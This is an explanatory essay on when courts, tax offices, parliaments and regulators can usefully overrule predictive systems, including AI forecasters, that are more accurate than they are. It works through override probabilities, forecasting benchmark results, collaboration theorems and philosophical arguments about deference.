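# Can institutions still overrule a system that predicts better than they do?

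## What it means for an institution to overrule a better predictor

Courts, regulators, central banks and parliaments increasingly use *predictive systems*, which are models that give a probability for a case or an event. They range from points-based risk scores to large AI models. On some tasks these systems are right more often than the officials who use them. The officials nearly always keep the legal power to reject a system's prediction. Psychologists, lawyers, economists and computer scientists have each studied part of the question of whether officials can still use that power well.

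Take a judge at a bail hearing, who must either release a defendant until trial or send him to jail. On her screen is a risk score. The court's software has worked it out from the defendant's age, his convictions and the hearings he has missed before, and it corresponds to a 30% chance that he will miss the next one if she lets him go. Below the score is a line of advice: detain. (The numbers are fictional, but many American courts use software of roughly this kind.)

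The 30% is a *prediction*, the proposal to detain is a *recommendation*, and the judge's order to jail or release the defendant is the *decision*. Turning the prediction into a recommendation requires a threshold, which somebody had to choose. Suppose the county chose 25%. Let D be the harm of jailing a defendant, C the harm of a missed hearing and p the probability of one. Release carries an expected harm of p × C, so jail is the lesser harm only when p × C is greater than D, or p is greater than D/C. A threshold of 25% therefore implies that a missed hearing is four times as bad as a spell in jail. A judge who thinks it is only twice as bad needs a probability above 50% to detain someone, so she can fully believe the 30% and still send the defendant home.

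She might also doubt the 30% itself. Perhaps the defendant's lawyer has just told her that his client missed earlier hearings because he was in hospital, and the software has no field for hospital stays. Relevant facts that the human has and the system lacks are *private information*. The system's better track record is evidence against her when she disputes the probability, but not when she judges how bad jail is.

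If she releases him, that is an *override*, a decision by an authorised person or body that departs from the system's recommendation. *Deference* means adopting the recommendation because it is the system's, without independently judging the case. A judge who reads the file and concludes that the defendant should be detained is not deferring, even if the system recommended detention. Deference is hard to count because the court's records would contain the same order if she had simply signed what the screen showed.

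Psychologists use the term *automation bias* for the tendency to follow a machine's output even when available evidence shows it to be wrong. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject the output after seeing the machine err, even when it still does better than people. A single judge could show both, ignoring the score for a month after a notorious mistake and relying on it too much on busy Fridays.

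*Accuracy* is how close a system's forecasts come to what happens. *Calibration* is a narrower property. A system is calibrated if events it gives probability p happen in a share p of cases, so about thirty of every hundred defendants it scores at 30% miss court. A calibrated system can still be useless. If one defendant in five misses court, a program that prints 20% for everybody is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell defendants apart. Even a very good system leaves plenty of uncertainty in single cases, since about seventy of the hundred defendants scored at 30% would turn up. A judge who overrides the system to release one of them and sees him back in court has learned almost nothing about whether the override was wise, because it takes many cases to find out.

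### Four parts of the competence to disagree

An institution's *competence to disagree* is its combined authority, information, skill and incentive to reject a system's output when there is good reason to. One person rarely has all four. In a court, for example, a clerk may know the facts and a statistician may understand the model, but only the judge can sign the order.

A judge's authority to overrule a predictive score is durable. Under a statute or court rule, she decides and the score is only advisory, and the rule stays in force until someone repeals it. The other conditions for overruling the score have to be maintained. She needs facts that the software lacks, or at least access to the facts it used. She needs the skill to estimate from a file how likely a defendant is to return to court, and enough understanding of the model to guess where it will fail. She also must not face worse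 consequences for disagreeing with the score than for following it.

Suppose that ten years later, judges in the same court have exactly the authority their predecessors had to overrule the score, but would be rash to use it. The county has cut the jobs of the interviewers who used to telephone defendants' employers and families before each hearing, since the score made no use of the calls. The judges who once set bail without a score have retired, and their successors have never done it. If a judge releases a defendant against the software's advice and he commits a robbery, the newspaper names her, whereas a colleague who followed the advice can point to the software.

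A parliament can have the same problem. Its members are free to vote down a budget that rests on the treasury's forecast, but they have no way of knowing when they should if every economist able to build a rival forecast works for the treasury.

### Clinicians against formulas

Doubts about expert judgement are much older than this software. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a short book about whether a clinician who studies a case forecasts better than a formula. He gathered studies that compared the two at predicting success in training or schooling, return to crime, and recovery from psychosis. He counted sixteen to twenty relevant studies, depending on how strict the criteria were, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the clinician or better.

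Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, distinguish clinical from mechanical prediction by how each combines data. In the clinical method, a person weighs the facts informally, sometimes after talking with colleagues, while the mechanical method uses an equation or other fixed procedure. Both methods can use the same facts, including an interviewer's ratings.

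*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the most commonly cited count, pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. It did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%. The popular summary that formulas beat experts is therefore a little too strong, because the two were about equally accurate in roughly half the studies, though the formula still costs less in those cases. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covers 67 studies of mental health practitioners, also found statistical methods more accurate, by 13% in its most stringent sample.

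In this literature, people are good at noticing and collecting facts, and their main weakness is combining a dozen of them into one number. So the judge who knows about the hospital may have something to contribute, but she may also give that fact too much weight.

Meehl's examples all involved many similar cases with recorded outcomes. Wars, elections and interest rates provide far fewer such cases, and for a long time formulas were little help in predicting them. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting checkable predictions from political and economic experts and tracking which came true. As Harford (2026) retells it in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, the experts did poorly too, barely beating chance. Tetlock later identified a small group of people who did forecast well, whom he called superforecasters, and they are now the standard against which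 mach ​ine forecasters are measured.

### How AI forecasters compare with the best people

An AI forecaster is usually a general model such as ChatGPT or Claude inside a program that directs it through many steps of research. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked one from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The forecast took five minutes and cost $8, and it gave a probability of 7% with 212 sources. A rival company's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but nobody can check these forecasts until 2040, so evidence about such systems has to come from contests on questions that are settled sooner.

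Forecasting contests usually measure accuracy with the Brier score. They can't simply count right answers, because the count depends on how easy the questions are, and a forecast of 30% is neither right nor wrong. If f is the forecast and o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score is (f − o)², and lower is better. A forecast of 30% scores 0.09 if the event doesn't happen and 0.49 if it does. For an event with true probability p, the expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which is smallest when f equals p, so forecasters can't expect to improve their score by reporting a probability higher or lower than the one they believe.

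*Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) proposes the Brier Index because squared units mean little to most readers. The index is one minus the square root of the average Brier score, expressed as a percentage. Perfect foresight scores 100, and answering 50% to every question scores 50. Someone who gave 70% to every event that happened and 30% to every event that didn't would score 70. A score of 70 does not mean that 70% of the answers were correct.

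The index is the headline number on ForecastBench, a running benchmark that draws half its questions from data series such as share prices and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For the leading system, built by the company Cassi AI, the test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41, far too high to reject equality. On the market questions, which call for more judgement about one-off events, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, the first model to do so. By October, according to Harford, superforecasters scored 68.9 overall, the best AI systems 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8.

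The human data in that comparison are old. Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* (July 2026) that the data come from a single exercise in July 2024, and that the forecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, even though much of their skill comes from discussion and updating. The firm has an obvious interest here, but the Forecasting Research Institute also concedes that its statistical method for linking the 2024 results to the present becomes less reliable with time, and it has announced a new human round for autumn 2026.

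A subtler worry is that entrants may have copied the market, since they could see a recent market price for each market question. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, compared 527 entries with that price in *The Copier Line* and found that 442 did demonstrably worse. None did demonstrably better once the analysis allowed for running 527 tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, came closest. The finding of parity still more or less holds. But before buying such a system, an institution should ask how much it improves on the market price, which a central bank, for example, can already look up for free.

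Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids the problem of the old baseline by having people and bots answer the same new questions in the same season. It hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots and, on yes-or-no questions, uses each team's median forecast. Its peer score, described in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, compares one prediction with all the others on the same question. With two teams, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they gave to the actual outcome. If the event happens, a team that said 60% beats a team that said 50% by about 18 points.

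In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led the bots by 20 points per question. In spring 2026, Metaculus found that the professionals led by 1.25 points per question over 99 shared questions, with a 95% confidence interval running from a professional lead of 4.87 to a bot lead of 2.37. The professionals won 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. The newest result, published on December 1, 2026, put ten professionals ahead of the top ten bots by 0.26 points per question (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026). On a yes-or-no question, that is roughly the difference between a forecast of 50.13% and one of 50%. The p-value was 0.935, meaning that two equally good teams would produce a gap at least this large more than nine times in ten. This doesn't prove the teams are equal, but it shows very little sign of a human lead. Four of the ten professionals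 still beat every bot.

In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus as evidence that professionals win "by a large margin". That was fair at the time, but with the two seasons published since, the Metaculus results no longer support the claim. On ordinary questions that settle within months, AI forecasters are now about as good as the best human forecasters found so far. Most officials are not superforecasters, and if Tetlock's specialists are any guide, a typical ministry already forecasts less accurately than AI on such questions.

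But many of the questions a ministry faces are conditional, such as what will happen if parliament passes a bill. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, and that the experts he spoke to still ranked AI systems below top superforecasters. Even a correct conditional forecast may not show what a policy would cause. Inflation may be likely to be high next year if the central bank raises rates, simply because banks raise rates when inflation is already high, but the bank needs to know what effect the rise would have. Forecasts about AI itself have also been poor. Alexander notes that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics,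 within the year, and it did. A single miss at 5% could be bad luck, but he describes misses in the same direction year after year, which shows that forecasters who do well in most fields are poorly calibrated on AI.

All these comparisons, from Meehl's to Metaculus's, set people against machines, but the bail judge sees the machine's answer before she decides. Even if the formula beats her when she works alone, she might beat it by using its answer and adding what she knows about the hospital. Researchers call this *complementarity*, meaning that human and system together do better than either alone. She might also add only noise. Any institution in her position therefore faces two questions. The first is whether its overrides improve its decisions, and there is some evidence on this from bail records and from weather services that work with strong hurricane models. The second is whether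 an institution that makes good overrides today could still make them in a decade, or whether it will have suffered *skill erosion*, the loss of the ability to do a task unaided because a system usually does it.

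## When rejecting a more accurate system makes decisions better: the probabilities

Suppose a tax office uses software to judge whether each return is fraudulent. The software is right 90% of the time, and an inspector who reads the same returns is right 75% of the time. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, because the answer is either yes or no. Overruling the software therefore improves the office's decisions only if the inspector is right in more than half of those disagreements.

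Let s be the software's accuracy and h the inspector's. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so she is as likely to be wrong on a return the software gets wrong as on one it gets right. Then the software is right and the inspector is wrong in s(1 − h) of cases, which is 0.9 × 0.25, or 22.5%. The inspector is right and the software is wrong in h(1 − s) of cases, which is 0.75 × 0.1, or 7.5%. They disagree in 30% of cases, and she is right in a quarter of those.

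The odds are therefore 3 to 1 against her before she adds anything. To overcome them, she needs private information that is more than three times as likely if she is right as if the software is. Say she thinks a return is fraudulent, the software classifies it as honest, and a bank then tells her about an undeclared account. If such accounts are five times as common with fraudulent returns as with honest ones, the odds move from 3 to 1 against her to 5 to 3 in her favour. But if she usually hears from the bank before making up her mind, her 75% accuracy already reflects its information, and she can't count it again.

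| Software right | Inspector right | They disagree | Inspector right when they disagree | Odds against her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 30% | 25% | 3 to 1 |
| 99% | 75% | 25.5% | 2.9% | 33 to 1 |
| 90% | 60% | 42% | 14.3% | 6 to 1 |

The last column is the software's odds of being right divided by the inspector's, or [s/(1 − s)] ÷ [h/(1 − h)]. Improving the software's accuracy from 90% to 99% removes nine-tenths of its errors and raises this ratio elevenfold. If the inspector's accuracy falls to 60%, perhaps because she now rarely judges a return unaided, the ratio doubles. She would also disagree with the software more often, and each objection would be less likely to be right.

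### When both make the same mistakes

Independence is a generous assumption. The inspector and the software look at the same form, and a well-forged invoice may fool both.

Both accuracy figures include the cases where the software and the inspector are both right. So the share of cases where only the software is right exceeds the share where only the inspector is right by the gap in accuracy, here 15 percentage points. This holds however their errors are related, so the more accurate party is always right more often when they disagree. If their errors are independent, the inspector catches 75% of the software's errors, and the odds against her in a disagreement are 3 to 1. If she catches only 30%, she alone is right in 3% of cases and the software alone in 18%, so the odds against her are 6 to 1. Even if she caught every one of the software's errors, they would be 2.5 to 1.

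Measurements of this overlap are recent. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, put 3,957 questions to an AI model and to committees of three people, asking for example whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. The model was right 65.3% of the time and the committees 62.5%. If their errors had been independent, the committees would have been right and the model wrong on about 21.7% of questions, but the actual figure was 12.7%. In an earlier test, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found a wider gap in accuracy, 68.9% for the AI against 49.9% for a majority of human raters. The raters were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of items, compared with about 15.5% if their errors had been independent. When only one side was right, the odds were therefore roughly 3 to 1 that it was the AI, up from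 2.2 to 1 under independence. Both studies used laypeople hired online, and a tax inspector's errors might overlap with a machine's either more or less than theirs did.

Shared evidence causes a different problem when someone combines two opinions. Suppose a disease affects 1% of patients, and a doctor's observations and an AI's analysis each make it 20 times more likely. Each alone gives odds of 20 to 99, or about 17%. If they relied on different evidence, the two factors multiply to give odds of 400 to 99, or about 80%. But if both relied on the same blood test, the probability is still about 17%, and a doctor who multiplies the factors anyway will wrongly put it at 80%.

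Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, call this mistake correlation neglect and model its effects. When the overlap in evidence is small, people who make the mistake still gain from seeing the AI's output. When it is moderate, a weak AI makes their decisions worse than they would be unaided. When it is large, working together is never best, and people should work alone until the AI is good enough to replace them. In all three cases the AI alone eventually does best as it improves, but only because the model assumes that people never learn to discount evidence they have already counted.

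The inspector may also not know how good the software is, especially if the vendor replaces it every few months. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when an expert making a numerical estimate can be sure of gaining from an AI of uncertain quality. Their condition is γ < δN, where γ is the largest covariance she considers possible between her errors and the AI's, δ is the smallest she considers possible between the AI's estimate and the truth, and N is the share of the variation in her own estimates that is noise. A better expert has a smaller N, so her errors must covary less with the AI's for the gain to be guaranteed.

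Byun and Wilder also found that human and AI errors were positively correlated, at 0.22 for predictions of social-science experiments and 0.96 for questions from ForecastBench. The second figure is hard to believe because the human forecasters' average squared error on ForecastBench is 0.514 in their data, about twice what anyone would get by always answering 50%.

### Broken legs

Paul Meehl, who championed formulas over clinicians in the 1950s, also supplied the standard example of a justified override. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that he has just broken his leg. If a newly broken leg is 100 times as common among people who stay at home as among people who go out, the odds that he will go should fall from 9 to 1 in favour to 9 to 100, a probability of about 8%.

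The broken leg passes the test easily. It isn't among the formula's inputs, anyone can check it, and its effect is obvious without statistics. Broken legs are also too rare for a statistician to have estimated their effect from past cinema visits, so a better formula of the same kind wouldn't help much.

The bail judge's news about the hospital is weaker evidence, but it may not need to be strong. Her defendant's 30% risk of missing court corresponds to odds of 3 to 7, and the county's 25% threshold to odds of 1 to 3. The news would bring him below the threshold if it were more than about 1.3 times as common among defendants who turn up as among those who don't. For a defendant scored at 90%, it would have to be more than 27 times as common. So when a calibrated system gives a probability, how strong the evidence for an override must be depends on how far the case is from the threshold. The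 3-to-1 and 33-to-1 figures are averages for systems that give only a yes or no.

People tend to overestimate how often they have found a fact that justifies overruling the software. Nearly every file contains something unusual, and it's easy to tell a story about why it matters. But the unusual fact may predict nothing, or the software may already capture it indirectly, as when a long illness shows up as a gap in employment. Officials seldom discover the mistake, because a single outcome is little evidence of whether they were right to overrule the software.

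False alarms can make overrides do more harm than good. Suppose one return in a hundred contains a real broken leg, which the inspector spots and the software gets wrong. She also imagines a broken leg in one in ten of the other returns, where the software has its usual accuracy of 90%. For every hundred returns, she makes about eleven overrides, which fix two errors (one of them by luck) and create nine. She would break even with five imagined broken legs for every four real ones.

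The two seem hard to tell apart. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers, cites work by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people relied too much on an algorithm when their own insight was worth more, and too little when it was worth less. Economists have used bail records to measure how well judges use facts that the score leaves out.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that no fixed rule for combining a person's probability with a system's is safe in general. If people can't tell when to trust themselves, the office therefore can't count on averaging the two probabilities, or following whichever party is more confident, to solve the problem.

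The setting has two or more parties, each of whom gives a calibrated probability for a yes-or-no question. A *collaboration strategy* is a fixed function that turns those probabilities into a yes or a no, and its accuracy is the share of cases it gets right. A strategy is *reliable* if it meets the very weak requirement of being at least as accurate as the least accurate party in every possible setting with calibrated parties. A strategy is *non-collaborative* if it always gives the same party's answer when nobody is certain, with a fixed way of breaking that party's ties at 50%. The theorem is that every reliable strategy is non-collaborative.

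A small example built by their method shows how averaging fails. The office has 18 returns:

| Returns | Fraudulent? | Software | Inspector | Average, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 75% | 33% | Yes (wrong) |
| 6 | Yes | 75% | 100% | Yes |
| 1 | Yes | 100% | 33% | Yes |
| 2 | No | 33% | 75% | Yes (wrong) |
| 6 | Yes | 100% | 75% | Yes |
| 1 | Yes | 33% | 100% | Yes |

The software and the inspector are both calibrated. Each gives a 75% probability of fraud to eight returns, six of which are fraudulent, and 33% to three, one of which is. If they classify returns above 50% as fraudulent and the rest as honest, each makes three mistakes, but applying the same rule to the average of their probabilities produces four.

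The general proof works the same way. If a rule doesn't always follow the software, it contradicts the software at some pair of probabilities. Peng and colleagues build a set of cases around that pair (the bottom half of the table) in which the rule does worse than the software and no better than the inspector. Since the rule doesn't always follow the inspector either, they can build another set in which it does worse than her and no better than the software. Mixing the two sets in equal parts keeps the inspector and the software calibrated and averages the accuracies, so the rule ends up less accurate than both.

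The exception is when a calibrated party gives a probability of exactly 0% or 100%, because that party is then always right, whatever the others think. A rule can therefore put one party in charge and let the other overrule it only when certain, which is roughly Meehl's broken-leg case. A probability of 95% isn't enough, because an inspector who gives 95% may be right far less often in the cases where the software disagrees. But people are sometimes certain and wrong, so an inspector's certainty doesn't guarantee that the inspector is right.

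The theorem shows that no rule for combining the parties works in every conceivable office, but averaging may still work in all the actual ones. It also applies only to yes-or-no answers scored as right or wrong. Peng and colleagues note that if an office has to publish a probability and is scored by squared error, the plain average is always at least as good as the worse party. That guarantee covers a central bank that publishes a probability of recession, but not a court that must detain or release a defendant.

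One of the two ways around the theorem is to combine judgments whose errors are independent. For example, three inspectors who are each right 75% of the time, and who err independently, are right 84% of the time by majority vote. But nobody can promise that a human's errors will be independent of a machine's, and the studies by Shi and Xu suggest that they rarely are.

The other is data on how the human's errors relate to the system's. Anyone who kept records of the 18 returns would notice that whenever one of the two gives 75% and the other 33%, the return is honest. A rule that includes this pattern gets all 18 right. To collect such data, an office has to write down the inspector's answer before she sees the software's, and later find out whether the return was honest.

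Even then, the data may contain no usable pattern. Xu and colleagues used part of their data to set confidence-based rules for choosing between human and AI answers, then tested the rules on the rest. A perfect chooser would have gained 8.9 percentage points over the AI alone, but their best rule gained 0.4. On questions about deception, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and human answers. Even with the best rule for each combination, the average result was 0.3 points below the better of the human and AI answers alone.

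Two later papers narrow the options further. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) proves that even an ideal combination of a calibrated human and a calibrated model doesn't stay calibrated with respect to the human's information, unless developers adapt the model to what the human knows. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) considers rules whose result always lies between the two parties' probabilities. On a yes-or-no question, such a rule can never beat whichever party was closer on that case. This is a harsh standard, since a rule can fail it every time and still beat each party on average. But in the disease example, such a rule would have to return 17%, because the doctor and the AI each gave that probability, while the right answer given their separate evidence was 80%.

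An institution that wants a good partner may also be wrong to buy the most accurate system. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) models a person who sees some features of a case and a machine that sees others. The person either decides the case or hands it over entirely. In the paper's example, nobody uses a flight-booking assistant for business trips, so its designer should make it as good as possible at personal ones, even if its overall accuracy falls. In the model, the best teammate can be better than the most accurate standalone system by an arbitrarily large factor. Likewise, a tax office that always judges large companies' returns itself should ignore how accurate a vendor's system is on those returns.

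### Disagreeing about costs

So far, the inspector has thought the software was wrong about a fact. A bail judge who believes the 30% estimate and still releases the defendant disagrees with the county about how bad the possible outcomes are.

Call it wrongful release if she frees a defendant who then misses court, and wrongful detention if she jails one who would have turned up. Let the harms be R and W, and the risk p. Detention is better when pR is greater than (1 − p)W, or p is above W/(W + R). If wrongful release counts three times as much as wrongful detention, the threshold is 1/(1 + 3), or 25%, and a defendant at 30% goes to jail. If the two count equally, the threshold is 50% and he goes home. Someone who thinks it ten times worse to jail a person needlessly would need a risk above 91%. (Counting jail as a harm to everyone jailed, including those who would have missed court, turns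 the three-to-one ratio behind the 25% threshold into four to one. The decisions are the same.)

The 3-to-1 and 33-to-1 bars don't apply to this kind of disagreement. But if the judge thinks the county is too harsh, her objection applies to every defendant at 30%, and changing the threshold would be fairer than releasing only those who come before her. An individual override makes more sense when the consequences are unusual, for example if the defendant is the only carer of a small child.

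The court's records rarely show whether a judge overrode the system because they disagreed with its probabilities or because they weighed the harms of release and detention differently. Counting how many released defendants later missed court will therefore make the second kind of judge look like a bad forecaster.

A recommendation can also change how bad each kind of error seems to the judge. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) describes a judge who fears the repercussions of releasing someone the algorithm recommended jailing. Suppose the prospect of blame makes a wrongful release feel nine times as bad as a wrongful detention, instead of three times. Her threshold for jailing then drops from 25% to 10%. If the news about the hospital persuades her that the defendant's risk is 15%, she will still jail him, although the county's weights favour release.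 She has used her private information correctly, but it doesn't change her order.

### Forecasts of what a policy would do

A parliament deciding on a bill needs two *conditional forecasts*, one of what will happen if it passes the bill and one of what will happen if it doesn't. Both forecasts can be correct without showing what the bill would cause, as with interest rates and inflation.

Alexander gives the example of an American election, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. There's a 40% chance that the economy is already weak before the vote. The Democrats win 80% of the time if it is weak and 30% if it is strong. Whoever wins, the economy is bad the following year 70% of the time if it was weak before the vote and 20% if it was strong. The correct conditional forecasts are then a 52% chance of a bad economy if the Democrats win and 28% if they lose. The election result has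 no effect on the economy in this example, but a voter might conclude from these forecasts that electing the Democrats nearly doubles the risk.

The remedy is to compare cases with the same background conditions. The risk is 70% either way in weak economies and 20% either way in strong ones. Alexander points out that an AI could do this with many conditions at once. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations. It would be absurd to ask a human forecaster to work through them all, but an AI would only need more computing. He adds that nobody has studied how well this works, and it can only correct for conditions that somebody has thought of.

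FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* instead limits the method to decisions with one decider who has the full context, decides soon and can't easily reverse the choice. Presumably such a decision reveals little about the world that the decider didn't already know. A grant-maker may meet those conditions, but a parliament usually has no single decider and can often reverse its choices easily. The company sells these forecasts, so its claim to have validated them deserves some caution.

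Such forecasts are hard to check because if parliament rejects the bill, nobody learns what would have happened had it passed. A forecast of the bill's effect with everything else held equal is even harder to check. The forum post *forecasting the way i think about it* argues that nobody can score such a forecast, because a world in which only the policy changes never occurs.

Simulated worlds do allow scoring. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) paused eight games of Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, and replayed each one 1,000 times from the same point with different random numbers. The share of replays in which an event occurs is its true probability. The researchers asked 24 AI models for forecasts, revealed one fact about what happened after the pause, and asked again. Where the fact mattered, the models changed their forecasts in the right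 direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they got the size of the change wrong so often that their revised forecasts were on average no better than the originals. None beat a crude baseline that ignored the fact and used the frequency of similar events in other games.

Lee and colleagues also tested real interventions in a simulated epidemic where part of the population receives a vaccine on day 21. All 23 models with complete answers beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine. Without the vaccine, however, only 7 of 24 beat a textbook epidemic equation. These results probably understate what AI can do, because the researchers ran most models at their lowest reasoning setting and the baseline for Freeciv drew on other games the models never saw. Still, a health ministry that can run its own epidemic model may have something to add to an AI's forecast.

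Applying the override condition requires a figure for the system's accuracy, but there is hardly any record from which to calculate one for conditional questions about real policies. A system's good results on ordinary questions are some evidence that it will do well on these too, but not enough to justify a bar of 33 to 1. The ministry usually has no record on such questions either, so it can't assume its own judgement is better.

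### Forecasts that change what happens

A forecast can also change the probability of the event it describes. Suppose hospitals have an 80% chance of overflowing this winter if nobody is warned, and a public forecast of f makes people cautious enough to lower that chance to 0.8 − 0.6f. If the health ministry publishes 80%, the true risk falls to 32% and the forecast is far too high. The only forecast that is correct after people have read it is 50%, because 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. A forecast can also make an event more likely, as when a published warning that a bank might fail makes its customers withdraw their money.

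Institutions that act on thresholds make this worse. Suppose a regulator rescues any bank whose forecast risk of failure is above 50%, and a troubled bank fails 80% of the time without a rescue and 10% of the time with one. Any forecast above 50% triggers a rescue, which lowers the risk to 10%, and any other forecast leaves the risk at 80%. No single forecast is therefore correct, and the system can only be right by giving two conditional forecasts, 80% without a rescue and 10% with one.

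If the system gives only the 80% chance of failure, and the regulator acts on every such warning, nine in ten of those banks will survive. The warnings will then look like false alarms in the regulator's records. An official who judges the system by those records will start to overrule it, and four in five of the banks he leaves alone will fail.

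## Whether authority should follow accuracy: arguments from philosophy and law

If the tax inspector's errors are independent of the software's, she is wrong in three out of four of their disagreements. Some philosophers would conclude that she shouldn't weigh her own opinion against the software's at all. They hold *preemptionism*, the view that an authority's verdict replaces a person's own reasons instead of being added to them. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the idea in the 1980s to explain when people ought to obey the law, and Linda Zagzebski later applied it to beliefs.

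Their main argument is about track records. If the inspector always adopts the software's verdict, she is right 90% of the time. Suppose she instead treats the verdict as a strong consideration and follows her own view in a third of her disagreements with the software, or ten returns in every hundred. Unless she can tell when she is likely to be right, she will be right on 2.5 of those ten returns and wrong on 7.5, and her overall accuracy will fall to 85%. Giving her own view less weight only reduces the loss.

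Even Raz's version leaves room for some overrides, because he distinguishes great mistakes from clear ones. Someone who adds up thirty numbers may be out by thousands, and nobody will know without redoing the sum. But if exactly one of the numbers has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, the total is clearly wrong, even if the error is tiny. Raz takes no position on whether a clear mistake releases people from an authority's verdict, but he points out that such an exception would do little harm, since people can find a clear mistake without repeating the authority's reasoning. Meehl's broken leg is a similar exception.

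Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies this debate to machines and reviews the standard objections to preemptionism. Jennifer Lackey objects that it can trap people in corrupt communities. If a leader's word replaces all of a follower's own reasons, the follower has no way to notice that the leader is wrong. Christoph Jäger objects that people who replace their reasons with a verdict may hold a true belief without understanding why it is true. Lange thinks AI makes both problems worse, because users see a system's excellent record and assume it has already considered whatever they know, and because the system shows none of the hesitation that might make them doubt a human expert.

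A preemptionist can answer Lackey that the source's verdict replaces only the follower's reasons about the case, not any evidence that the source is unreliable. A tax office could learn from its audits that its software was getting worse without having an opinion about any single return. But that works only if the office learns the right answers, and an office that audits only the returns its software flags will never discover the frauds the software missed.

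The rival to preemptionism is the *total-evidence view*, on which the software's verdict is one weighty reason among others. On ordinary returns both views recommend the same decisions, because someone who weighs the evidence correctly will still follow the software when the inspector disagrees, given odds of 3 to 1 in its favor. The views differ on how confident the office should be. If their errors are independent, the software is right on about 96% of the returns where the inspector agrees with it and on 75% of those where she doesn't. A strict preemptionist would say 90% for both groups. The inspector's opinion is therefore worth recording even if it never changes a verdict, since the office can use it to decide which returns to check again.

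### Could an institution apply Lange's conditions?

Lange defends a total-evidence view, but the rule he derives from it is a default with exceptions. People should defer to an AI system with proven superiority in its field unless at least one of four conditions holds:

- The question lies outside the field in which the system has proved itself.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
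- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

A tax office could check whether a question is outside the system's field if the vendor states which taxpayers and years it tested the system on. A general AI model has no such boundary. Parliaments would have grounds not to defer on most bills, because hardly anyone has tested forecasts of the effects of real policies.

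Evidence of recurring errors is harder to use. Every system makes some errors repeatedly, and Lange doesn't specify how many are too many, or what to do if the officials' own errors are worse. An office also needs good records to find recurring errors.

The inspector doesn't meet the condition about a rival authority because the inspector isn't comparably reliable, but a second AI system might. The condition is much easier to apply than it used to be, because a forecast from a second system may cost only a few dollars. The office would still have to decide how large a disagreement must be to matter.

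Having reasons that the system plausibly did not consider is the easiest condition to meet, and it poses the greatest risk to accuracy. An inspector could meet it every time she imagined a broken leg, so she also has to ask whether the new fact is strong enough to reverse the verdict. Lange suggests that users could give the fact to the system and ask again. This is sensible, but the AI models in Lee and colleagues' simulated games often changed their forecasts by the wrong amount when given new information.

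A reason to stop deferring to the system is also not by itself a reason to overrule it. If the software flags a farm's return and the office finds that the software was never tested on farms, that weakens the case for believing the software without giving the office a reason to believe the inspector. The office may need to investigate further, which costs money that the software was meant to save.

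Lange concedes that few current systems qualify for deference, since they would need sustained accuracy, continuing checks and some way for users to detect failures. He thinks some narrow medical imaging systems come close. He also expects his rule to keep experts in practice, because they have to stay alert for exceptions. But the rule requires this alertness without ensuring it, and experts may stop looking for exceptions if they are rare.

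### A thousand spectators at a rodeo

Even an office that knows how reliable its software's predictions are may not be entitled to punish anyone based on them. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave the classic example in 1977. A thousand people watch a rodeo, but 501 of them climbed over the fence without paying. There were no tickets, and nobody saw who climbed. The organiser sues one spectator, chosen at random, for the price of admission. An ordinary civil case requires him to show only that his claim is more likely true than not, and the probability that this spectator didn't pay is 50.1%. Yet most people think he should lose. If he could win this case, he could win the same case against all thousand spectators, and collect again from the 499 who paid.

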